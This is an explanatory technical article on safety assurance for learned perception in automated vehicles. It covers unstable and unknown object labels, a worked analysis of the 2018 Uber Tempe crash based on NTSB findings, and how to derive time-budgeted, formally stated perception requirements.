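# Safety assurance for learned perception when object labels are unstable or unknown

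## How a perception system labels objects, and how labels become unstable or unknown

An automated vehicle's perception system is software that uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to build a description of the vehicle's surroundings many times a second. The vehicle uses this description to steer. The system usually contains a neural network that learned to find and name objects from examples in which people had marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians by hand. In each frame, the system assigns every object it finds a label, which is a class such as pedestrian, vehicle or unknown. A frame is one sensor reading, such as a camera image or a lidar sweep, together with the system's output for it.

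Learned labels can be unstable. A perception system may label an object "vehicle" in one frame, "bicycle" in the next and "unknown" in a third, although the object has not changed. Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after its software kept switching her label among these three. Safety assurance means showing that such behaviour does not make a vehicle unacceptably dangerous.

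In safety assurance, a hazard is a condition or behaviour of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as holding speed towards a person in its path. A wrong label does not always create a hazard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a road sign that requires a stop and was absent from the training data. If the network labels it as another sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light) in which the designers intend the vehicle to work. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use within that domain.

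### From sensor to motion plan

Autoware, an open-source driving system, has public documentation detailed enough to follow one object through the whole perception chain. Suppose a pedestrian stands beside a crosswalk some way ahead of the car. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the default lidar configuration of version 2.0.0. The chain begins with a cloud of points, some of which lie on the pedestrian, but the system has not yet detected an object or assigned a label.

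A detector turns the points into a list of objects, each with a position, a shape, a class and a score. The default detector covers a square that extends 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. Many detectors compute a score for each class before assigning a label. With $K$ classes, the scores $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are non-negative and sum to one. They are commonly computed with the softmax function, $c_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where the $z_k$ are the network's raw outputs. The label is the class with the largest score. In an invented example, scores of 0.47 for pedestrian, 0.45 for bicycle and 0.08 for vehicle give the label "pedestrian". If the first two scores swap in the next frame, the label changes to "bicycle" even though each of them has changed by only 0.02.

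The system then discards objects that score below a threshold, which is 0.35 in Autoware's default detector and 0.2 in one of its camera-only detectors. An object whose score fluctuates around the threshold appears in the output only intermittently.

The tracker joins the surviving detections into tracks, each of which records one object's position, speed and label over successive frames. For each batch of detections, it predicts where its existing tracks should now be, matches detections to them, updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones for unmatched detections. It publishes the result ten times a second. The label affects several of these steps, according to the documentation for Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*. Class-dependent limits on distance and area determine which detections may join which tracks. The class also determines the motion model, and the tracker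 runs its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side so that a track can switch between them. The tracker estimates a speed for unknown objects but does not publish it by default.

Path prediction then takes the tracks and a lane map and outputs probable future paths. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* requires the label as an input. For an optional learned predictor, Autoware groups labels into agent types and publishes paths only for the types selected in the configuration. If "unknown" is not one of the selected types, objects with that label get no predicted path from this predictor.

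Perception systems usually pass only the highest-scoring class to the predictor, as Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*. In their example, an established predictor gives sensible paths for a car labelled "car". When the same car is labelled "pedestrian", the predicted paths spread widely, which can abruptly change the plan of the vehicle making the prediction. They built a predictor that uses all the class scores instead. On driving data from Tokyo, its error three seconds ahead averaged 1.35 metres, against 1.41 metres for the same network with only the highest-scoring class and 1.52 metres for the established predictor. The gain is modest, but the classifier's first choice was right for 96.8% of objects in a hand-checked set from the same region, so the average error is a poor measure of performance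 in frames where the label is wrong.

The planner receives the predicted objects and chooses a path and speed. Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes the module that applies to the pedestrian in the example. The module has separate on-off settings for unknown objects, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, but none for cars. It compares the time the vehicle needs to reach the crossing point with the time the object needs, and plans a stop when the two are close. The label therefore determines whether the module considers the object. It also affects the object's estimated arrival time, which is based on a predicted path that depends on the label. Autoware also sends the planner obstacle points with no class attached, so the planner may still receive an obstacle whose label has been lost.

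### Class flicker and three errors that resemble it

Class flicker occurs when the label of a single tracked object changes repeatedly although the object itself has not changed. A cyclist who dismounts and walks may rightly receive a new label, which would not count as flicker. The sequences below are invented, and each entry gives a track number and a label in five successive frames.

| Case | Output over five frames | What went wrong |
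|---|---|---|
| Class flicker | 7 pedestrian, 7 bicycle, 7 pedestrian, 7 unknown, 7 pedestrian | The label |
| Missed detection | 7 pedestrian, 7 pedestrian, nothing, nothing, 7 pedestrian | The detection |
| Track jump | 7 pedestrian, 7 pedestrian, 7 vehicle, 7 vehicle, 7 vehicle | The matching: track 7 now follows a parked car |
| Steadily wrong label | 7 vehicle in all five frames | The label, with no change to reveal it |

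Loose terminology in the literature can lead readers to confuse missed detections with label changes. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for detecting objects in video on small devices, uses "detector flicker" for a missed detection in which a visible object's score briefly drops below the threshold. Its remedy is to retain a recent confident detection for at most two missed frames, because windows of five or eight frames left outdated boxes in the output and reduced accuracy. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes existence uncertainty, which is about whether an object is there at all, from classification uncertainty, which is about whether it is, for example, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The runtime monitor in *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*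 (2021) checks for object loss and label flips separately. On a public driving dataset, it caught a truck whose label changed to tram from one frame to the next.

Track jumps are harder to separate because the tracker uses labels. Autoware's default table of permitted matches between detections and tracks divides eight classes into blocks of one, four and three, and classes match only within their block. The rows are not named in the documentation, but the block sizes fit unknown; car, truck, bus and trailer; and motorcycle, bicycle and pedestrian. If that reading is right, a pedestrian whose label flips to "car" cannot stay on the old track. The old track receives no updates and expires, by default after one second, while a new one starts beside it. The log then contains two short tracks with stable labels, although there was only one object and its label changed. Trackers also assign new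 IDs for reasons unrelated to labels. Autoware warns that crowds and occlusion can produce a "new" pedestrian at a crosswalk where nothing has changed, and that the vehicle may then stop suddenly.

A steadily wrong label passes any test of stability. Smoothing can even create one, by holding on to whichever class won the early votes.

The best public count of label changes comes from Ivanovic and colleagues, who examined 1,118 hours of driving data from Lyft's test fleet in Palo Alto. The highest-scoring class changed at least once for 2.1% of all tracked road users and objects. The data contain about 20 million objects, so roughly 430,000 changed label. Only 14,500 of those switched between two named classes, so nearly all the instability involved "unknown". Ivanovic and colleagues also tried a majority vote over five frames, or half a second, but it corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases,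 which suggests that most of the changes were not single-frame noise. The scores gave little warning of a change, since the top class held more than 90% of the total on average. The 2.1% figure should not be applied to other vehicles, because it comes from one fleet's software of several years ago, includes objects that changed only once, and leaves out any object whose track broke when its label changed.

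### Why labels become unstable

Distance is the most obvious cause of unstable labels. A distant object returns few pixels or lidar points, so small differences between frames have a large effect. Nearby objects can be mislabeled too, as in the Lyft data, where a pedestrian right beside the vehicle was labeled "car" while waiting to cross. Partial occlusion hides the features that distinguish similar classes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on traffic-sign recognition in vehicles, describes a partly hidden sign whose label alternates between two look-alike classes for several seconds. Changes in light can also alter the image while the object stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues count a large change in output after such an input change as brittleness, a general weakness of neural networks. Composite objects, such as a person pushing a bicycle, show features of two classes at once, in proportions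 that change with the viewing angle.

Labels can also become unstable because class definitions overlap, a cause that lies outside the network. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, explain that when a definition can be read in several ways, the people who label the training examples disagree, and developers are unsure which examples belong in the set. The paper defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, which settles the case of the person pushing a bicycle, but some class sets are defined less carefully.

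### Four origins of an "unknown" output

In the Lyft data, collected in Palo Alto, 71.8% of objects were labeled "unknown", compared with 0.1% in the Tokyo data that Ivanovic and colleagues released. Differences between the cities can't explain a gap this large, so the two systems must use the label differently or filter their output differently. At least four distinct events can lead to an "unknown" label.

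If the detector finds an object but gives every class a low score, the object may be ambiguous among the classes the system knows, and another frame may well resolve it. *Beyond Benchmarks* treats "unknown" as this kind of uncertain prediction. Its software keeps a locked sign name despite later "unknown" outputs, but quickly replaces a locked "unknown" once a named class has enough votes. Low scores do not reliably reveal objects outside the known classes, however. Softmax scores sum to one whatever the input, so with five classes the highest can never fall below 0.2, and an object outside the class set can still score 0.9 as a car. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading such scores as the probability that a label is correct.

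The label "unknown" has a different meaning when it is a catch-all class. Developers collect examples of miscellaneous objects and train "unknown" or "other" as a class like any other, so the system can output it with high confidence. The Tokyo data appear to contain such a class. Ivanovic and colleagues used entropy, $-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k$, to measure how widely the scores were spread over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has the entire score and about 2.4 when eleven classes have equal scores. It averaged 1.10 for cars and 0.05 for unknown objects, which fits a catch-all class better than uncertainty among named classes. Configuration can also produce a catch-all. In Autoware's *label based euclidean cluster*, a table maps the classes of a trained network to output labels, including "unknown", so an object that the network has assigned to a named class may still be output as "unknown".

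Software can detect objects in lidar data without a classifier. It removes ground points, groups neighbouring points into clusters and reports each cluster as an unnamed object. Autoware.Auto's *euclidean_cluster_nodes*, from a related project, explains that this is done because planners need to know where there are things the vehicle could hit. A cluster is good evidence that something solid occupies a place, but it doesn't show what the object is or how it will move.

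Finally, a novelty detector may have raised an alarm, which means that the current input differs from the training data. Czarnecki and Salay mention one design, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training inputs and so rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The difference may come from an unfamiliar object or equally from a sensor that has shifted on its mount.

Labeling all four cases "unknown" discards information a planner could use. If a score is ambiguous, waiting a few frames may be reasonable if time allows. If a solid cluster is in the lane, its missing label doesn't matter. After a novelty alarm, other labels in the same frame may also deserve less trust. Autoware keeps some of this information as far as the tracker, which has settings for whether to trust each input channel's classes, sizes and orientations, but for crosswalks it has only one switch for "unknown".

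### Unknown labels and unforeseen situations

Safety engineers also use "unknown" for situations they did not foresee. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without an equipment fault, sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Madala and Do, in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, show that what is unknown to the model, the vehicle and the engineers can differ. For example, a pedestrian is unknown to a network trained only on traffic signs, but not to a vehicle that has a second network for pedestrians.

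A perception system can label an object "unknown" even though the engineers foresaw it, and it can give a familiar label to an object they did not foresee. A sofa on the carriageway may be labelled "unknown" in every frame, although the engineers expected debris of that kind and tested for it. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw electric scooters and that many datasets lack them, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. That label can be confident and steady even though the rider moves far faster than someone on foot. In a case of flicker, where a network recognises a sign in one frame and fails on it in the next, Madala and Do observe that the sign is within what the network has learned, but the engineers may not know the cause of the failure until they examine that frame. A count of unknown labels in a driving log therefore does not measure how many unforeseen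 situations the fleet has met.

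## The 2018 Tempe crash as a worked case

Public records show how Uber's software labeled the pedestrian in Tempe at each stage of the last six seconds before impact, and how the car responded. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software worked. The final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives more detailed speeds and assesses the causes.

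At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving north in the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. It was dark, but the road was dry and had street lighting. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

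### Six seconds of labels

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", its label for unknown objects. The labels from 5.2 seconds before impact onward came from the lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle (from radar) | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static | none |
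| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | alternates between static and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's path | plan to steer around it on the right |
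| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | audible alert, plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | no new label | no new path | operator takes the wheel |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the earlier report has "unknown" where the final report has "other", but both words refer to the same output. Until the very end, the small loss of speed in the last rows came from the software slowing the car for a right turn at the next junction, not from any response to the pedestrian. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

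The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it alternated between predicting that she would stay where she was and that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so neither required braking.

The pedestrian's positions alone would have supported a better prediction. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and by 1.5 seconds before impact part of the tracked object was in the car's lane. The left lane was 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so she and the bicycle covered roughly four metres in 2.4 seconds, which is walking pace. A straight line through those positions crosses the car's path.

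The software planned only one manoeuvre, which relied on its prediction that the object was static. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass the object on the right. But the woman was walking from left to right, into the space the car would have used, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

### Why a changed label was dangerous

Four design choices turned an unstable label into a hazard. The most important was that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions when its label changed. For an object with a steady label, the software predicted a path from those positions and a goal typical of the class, such as following the lane. Working out which way something is moving takes at least two positions, so every label change forced the prediction to start again. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label changed too often for a useful history to build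 up.

The software also lost the woman's history when one sensor took over from another. The radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. The NTSB notes that the system still tracked her continuously until the crash. In the terms used earlier, this was class flicker rather than a missed detection, but the path predictor had little more information than if the track had broken.

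Discarded history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and for nearly all of that time the system predicted a path along the left lane, although the woman was walking across it. Most likely, the predictor gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to about a second of observed movement. A predictor that keeps an object's full position history can still be wrong if it gives too much weight to how objects of that class usually behave.

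The software's handling of objects labeled "other" added to the problem. It assigned them no goal, treated their current location as fixed, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. That is sensible for a box lying on the shoulder, but "other" meant only that the software could not identify the object, which is no reason to expect it to stay still.

Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from their observed velocity, but only while it continually labelled them as pedestrians. If the label had switched between "pedestrian" and anything else, the software would have lost that prediction too.

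The analysis in NTSB's final report states that the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them a goal of crossing midblock. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead says that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. A less clear passage in the NTSB report can support that reading, since it links the missing label to the missing crosswalk. The distinction matters for the repair because a better classifier would not fix a gap in the path predictor.

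Under these rules, a steady label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" would have kept the object's predicted path in the left lane. With a steady "other", the system would have treated the object as static until it reached the car's lane. Only a steady "pedestrian" could have led to an early prediction of crossing. A filter that held on to the first label, "vehicle", would therefore have removed the label changes from the log but probably would not have changed the outcome.

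The last design choice was to hold back braking for one second after the software detected an emergency, a delay Uber called action suppression. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

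If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator got no alert when the suppression began, so the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Distance and braking

The logged speeds are enough to check how much could still be done at 1.2 seconds. The distance a car needs to stop from speed $v$ at constant deceleration $a$ is

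$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 43 mph (19.2 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop ($19.2^2 / 14$). At that speed, the car covers about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Stopping before the point of impact would have required braking at about 8 m/s², which exceeded the software's limit.

The limit came from the software, not the brakes. Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of a little over 20 metres. In theory the car could have stopped, but with less than three metres to spare. A car at that speed covers three metres in about 0.15 seconds, so a short delay in building up brake pressure would have used up the margin.

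The jerk limit made the software's own position much worse. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the time that remained. Including this build-up, a stop from 43 mph takes about 39 metres, so the software had to start braking about two seconds before impact. At that moment its label for the woman was "bicycle" and its predicted path for her was in the next lane. (How to derive such a time budget in advance is the subject of the next section.)

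Braking could still have reduced the harm. At a constant 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have reached the woman at about 15 mph. With the jerk limit in force, it would have reached her at about 34 mph, only slightly below the actual 39. The suppression used up roughly 19 of the 23 metres, and braking over the remaining 4 could make little difference.

The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected to combining this delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact, because together they removed protection precisely when the rest of the system had already failed.

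### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then the path predictor kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking active while its own system was driving.

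Removing the suppression brought back the risk of braking hard for false alarms. Uber told NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but this was based on driving at up to 25 mph. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes about 9 metres, a third of the distance needed at 43 mph, so fewer situations call for hard braking. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

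At the investigators' request, Uber estimated the effect of the changes by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, at a distance of about 88 metres. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which would have prevented the crash.

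These are Uber's claims about its own software, based on replaying a single crash that its engineers already knew about. The software also included changes that Uber did not describe, so the replay cannot establish which changes mattered. In particular, it is weak evidence for the new rule on track history, because the rule is meant for cases in which the label keeps changing, and the new version labelled the woman correctly early on. A better test would feed the original sequence of labels to the new path predictor and check whether it still predicted a crossing.

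The simulation shows how much an early prediction helps. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away, and a deceleration of roughly 2.6 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The new braking rules alone could not have prevented the collision. If the 7 m/s² limit still applied, braking with the higher jerk limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 21 mph.

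### What the label caused and what it did not

The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention the label. It attributes the crash to the operator, who was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road and the driving system. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The other contributing factors are the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

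In a separate finding, the NTSB said Uber did not adequately manage the known limits of its system, including the system's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. The NTSB regarded classification errors as something to expect from any such system, and criticized Uber for having too little in place to catch them.

The unstable label and the rules attached to it explain why the software did not respond usefully between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact. An ordinary stop would have been enough at the start of that period, but by the end the car needed to brake hard. By then the software had correctly placed the object in the car's path, so its failure to brake hard from that point on resulted from the emergency rules rather than the label.

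The operator had more time to react than the software's late detection suggests. She was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Overall, it estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react.

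The operator's inattention was related to the software, because Uber relied on her to catch the software's expected errors. Research on monitoring shows that people do this badly, especially when failures are rare. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might also have intervened. Uber switched them off whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with automatic braking starting 1.4 seconds before impact would have occurred. In 17 of them, the braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph.

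Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about the speed of the car then. Track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, offer some independent support. Thatcham tested the same model at the same speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory system would probably have reduced the harm and may well have prevented the crash, even if the label history had been the same.

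Several of these gaps resulted from Uber's safety management. NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* records that the group had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 the group cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had found 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

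The clearest example is pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told NTSB that they met such pedestrians during tests. The fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Uber's trainers had therefore identified the hazard, but the path predictor still assigned no goal to a pedestrian crossing midblock. An effective risk assessment would have connected the hazard to this limitation and examined what the car would do if it met such a pedestrian and could not assign a stable label.

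## Deriving the requirement from hazards and time

A rule that a perception system must never change a label would miss the hazard, since a steady label can be just as dangerous. A useful requirement identifies the label errors that change what the vehicle does and sets a deadline by which they must stop. Engineers can derive one in six steps:

1. List every pair of classes the system can confuse, in both directions.
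2. Trace each confusion through path prediction and planning to the vehicle's behaviour.
3. Rate the harm that could follow.
4. Merge classes whose confusion changes nothing.
5. Calculate how long a label may stay wrong before a safe response becomes impossible.
6. Write the result as a sentence that a test can pass or fail, and try it on awkward cases.

### Tracing each confusion to its consequence

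A system with $n$ classes has $n(n-1)$ possible confusions, so four classes give 12 and eight give 56. Each pair of classes counts twice because the two directions of confusion can have different consequences. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, give the example that labelling a child as a dog may have worse consequences than labelling a dog as a child.

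The table below shows how five classification errors affect a hypothetical planner. Its path predictor assumes that vehicles follow their lane, that pedestrians and cyclists may cross at a speed typical of their class, and that unknown objects stay where they are.

| True object | Label | Predicted path | Vehicle's response | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | vehicle | along the lane | keeps its speed | severe injury |
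| Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | unknown | stays at the kerb | brakes only once the pedestrian is in its lane | severe injury |
| Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | bicycle | crosses quickly | may keep its speed, expecting the lane to be clear in time | severe injury |
| Parked car | pedestrian | may cross | brakes without need | collision from behind |
| Truck ahead | car | along the lane | the same as for a truck | none |

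The error in the third row is in the assumed speed. It is easy to overlook because pedestrians and cyclists both need protection and a planner may yield to both.

ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, rates risk by the severity of the harm and its likelihood. Mori and colleagues base their severity ranking on German penalties, which are lowest for a simple infraction and increase for hindering others, damaging property and injuring someone, in that order. They prioritize severity over likelihood because a vehicle cannot avoid every collision.

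An engineer can trace the effects of a label confusion by feeding altered labels to the actual planner or by reasoning from the rules of the road. Mori (2024), in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving*, rejects measures that depend on a neural planner because the results hold for only that planner, nobody has shown that planner to be valid, and it is hard to tell why its output changed. Mori instead assumes the worst case wherever the behaviour of the planner or of other road users is uncertain.

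This objection is weaker for a developer assessing one vehicle with one planner, since the planner is part of what the developer must assess. But an engineer who traced only Uber's software would have found no difference between "vehicle" and "bicycle", because the software predicted a path along the left lane for both. The engineer might then have merged the classes when the fault was in the path predictor. It is safer to merge two classes only if the planner and the road rules both treat them alike.

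### Choosing classes by what the vehicle must do

Mori and colleagues derive a class set from road law, using the German road traffic regulations as their example. They list what the regulations require of a driver and attach each requirement to the objects it concerns. For example, vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing, so they attach to pedestrians the requirement that the vehicle yield to them. The only requirement they attach to the carriageway is that the vehicle perceive it.

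A subclass inherits the requirements of the broader class, so the bus class has the general vehicle requirements as well as its own. The method then merges classes with identical requirements and arranges the rest in a tree, where each class adds requirements to those of its parent. If a class could go under two parents, Mori chooses the one whose requirements carry the heavier penalty.

Classes based only on road law are too coarse for safety. The same legal requirements may apply to a moose and a bird, but hitting the moose is far more dangerous. Mori and colleagues therefore split the legal classes further by the likely harm in a collision and by how erratically the object may move. They also add classes that people can recognise, because a tree and a wall may share a legal class but look very different.

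The method produced 39 legal classes and six more for safety, although the paper's discussion gives a total of 49. Among the object-detection driving datasets that Mori and colleagues examined, the largest class set has 23. The gap is smaller than it looks because about half of the legal classes are locations and other things a vehicle cannot collide with.

They conclude that most confusions between legal classes would lead a vehicle to break a traffic rule. They looked for cases in which a vehicle could safely treat an object as belonging to a stricter class, but only two of the four candidates they found held up. There are so few because a parent class in the tree has only the requirements its children share, so a vehicle that falls back on the parent when unsure drops the requirements specific to each child. To be cautious, it would have to satisfy the requirements of every class the object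 might belong to.

The result covers only one country's law and omits traffic sign types and changing states such as the colour of a traffic light. Mori and colleagues also say that the classes still need validation in the driving task. But the method gives a reason for each distinction, which a class set inherited from a dataset usually lacks.

Classes that call for the same behaviour can be treated as one response group. Suppose a planner and the local road rules treat cars, trucks and trailers alike but have special rules for buses. A system with Autoware's eight classes has six response groups, and the number of confusions to examine falls from 56 to 30. A label that alternates between "car" and "truck" no longer counts as a failure.

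### Calculating the time budget

The time budget runs from the first detection of an object to the last moment at which a safe response can begin. Suppose a vehicle travels at speed $v$ and would reach the object $T$ seconds after first detecting it. At that speed it would cover its braking distance, $v^2/(2a)$ for a constant deceleration $a$, in $v/(2a)$ seconds. If $t_d$ is the delay between a usable label and the start of braking, the time left for the label to settle is

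$$B = T - t_d - \frac{v}{2a}.$$

In this example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) first detects an object 5.6 seconds before impact, as in Tempe. The object is then 112 metres away. The example also assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is an invented figure. The table compares braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software, with gentler braking at 3 m/s², which is also invented.

| Braking rate | Braking distance | Calculation | Time budget | Whole frames at 10 Hz |
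|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 5.6 − 0.3 − 1.43 | about 3.9 s | 38 |
| 3 m/s² | 66.7 m | 5.6 − 0.3 − 3.33 | about 2.0 s | 19 |

The frame counts are rounded down because a label that settles one frame late misses the deadline. If the first detection is in frame 0, the label must be usable by frame 38 or frame 19.

The choice of braking rate halves or doubles the demand on perception, and physics does not determine that choice. A budget based on 7 m/s² requires hard braking whenever a label settles late, which endangers following traffic and leaves no braking capacity in reserve. The shorter budget, which assumes gentler braking, keeps hard braking available for other failures. Mori notes that a stricter requirement on perception makes planning easier but detection harder, and that safety principles alone do not determine the compromise. He uses measured human perception as the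 threshold.

The formula leaves out several things that shorten the budget. If deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³, the original jerk limit in Uber's software, the two budgets fall to about 3.2 and 1.7 seconds. A path predictor that needs half a second of steady labels before it produces a usable path shortens each budget by another half second. Stopping 5 metres short of the object removes another quarter of a second at this speed.

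Late detection matters more than any of these. If the vehicle first detects the object at 50 metres, the budget is about 0.8 seconds for braking at 7 m/s² and −1.1 seconds at 3 m/s², so gentle braking would already be too late when the object is detected. The vehicle must brake harder, respond before it has a label, or approach places where it may detect objects late more slowly.

The calculation also assumes that the object will be in the vehicle's path and that stopping is a safe response. The first assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Engineers can limit this pessimism by considering only objects that could physically reach the vehicle's path within some period, although Mori notes that the right length of that period is unclear. He also notes that stopping is not always valid. On a motorway, for example, engineers may need to calculate the budget for a lane change instead.

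### Turning the budget into a testable sentence

With the gentler braking rate, the example gives this requirement:

*When the vehicle travels at up to 20 m/s and first detects, at least 112 metres ahead, a road user that could enter its path, the system shall assign a label from the correct response group within 1.9 seconds and keep the label in that group until the vehicle has passed.*

Time is measured from when the system detects the object, so a system could gain time by detecting it late. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement on detection distance.

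*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) proposes a simpler requirement, prompted by the Tempe crash. A newly detected object must get a class within one second and keep that class until it disappears. The paper offers this requirement as an example and does not derive the one second from braking. One second fits both budgets in the table but is too long for the object first detected at 50 metres.

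They also suggest a relaxed version for systems that cannot meet the strict one, which requires the proper class in at least four of five frames. Whether that is safe depends on the path predictor. If every fifth label is wrong, a predictor that discards an object's positions whenever the label changes, as Uber's did, would never have more than four frames of history, while one that keeps the positions might be affected very little.

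### Writing the requirement in temporal logic

Software can check a recording against a requirement once the requirement is written in a formal language. Signal temporal logic, a common choice for control systems, describes how a fixed set of signals may change over time. It does not suit perception because the number of objects varies from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) handles this with statements about every object in a frame, its class and the system's confidence in that class. TQTL can therefore state that an object must keep its class.

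Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended TQTL into Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can also express how objects' regions overlap or move. In STPL, their one-second requirement becomes

$$\Box\,\forall Id_1@x.\big((C(Id_1)=0 \Rightarrow \psi_1)\wedge(C(Id_1)>0 \Rightarrow \psi_2)\big)$$

with

$$\psi_1 = \Diamond\big(\tau-x\le 1 \,\wedge\, \mathcal{F}-x\ge 1 \,\wedge\, \Box\,\exists Id_2.(Id_1=Id_2 \wedge C(Id_2)>0)\big)$$

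$$\psi_2 = \Box\,\forall Id_3.\big((\mathcal{F}-x\ge 1 \wedge Id_3=Id_1)\Rightarrow C(Id_1)=C(Id_3)\big).$$

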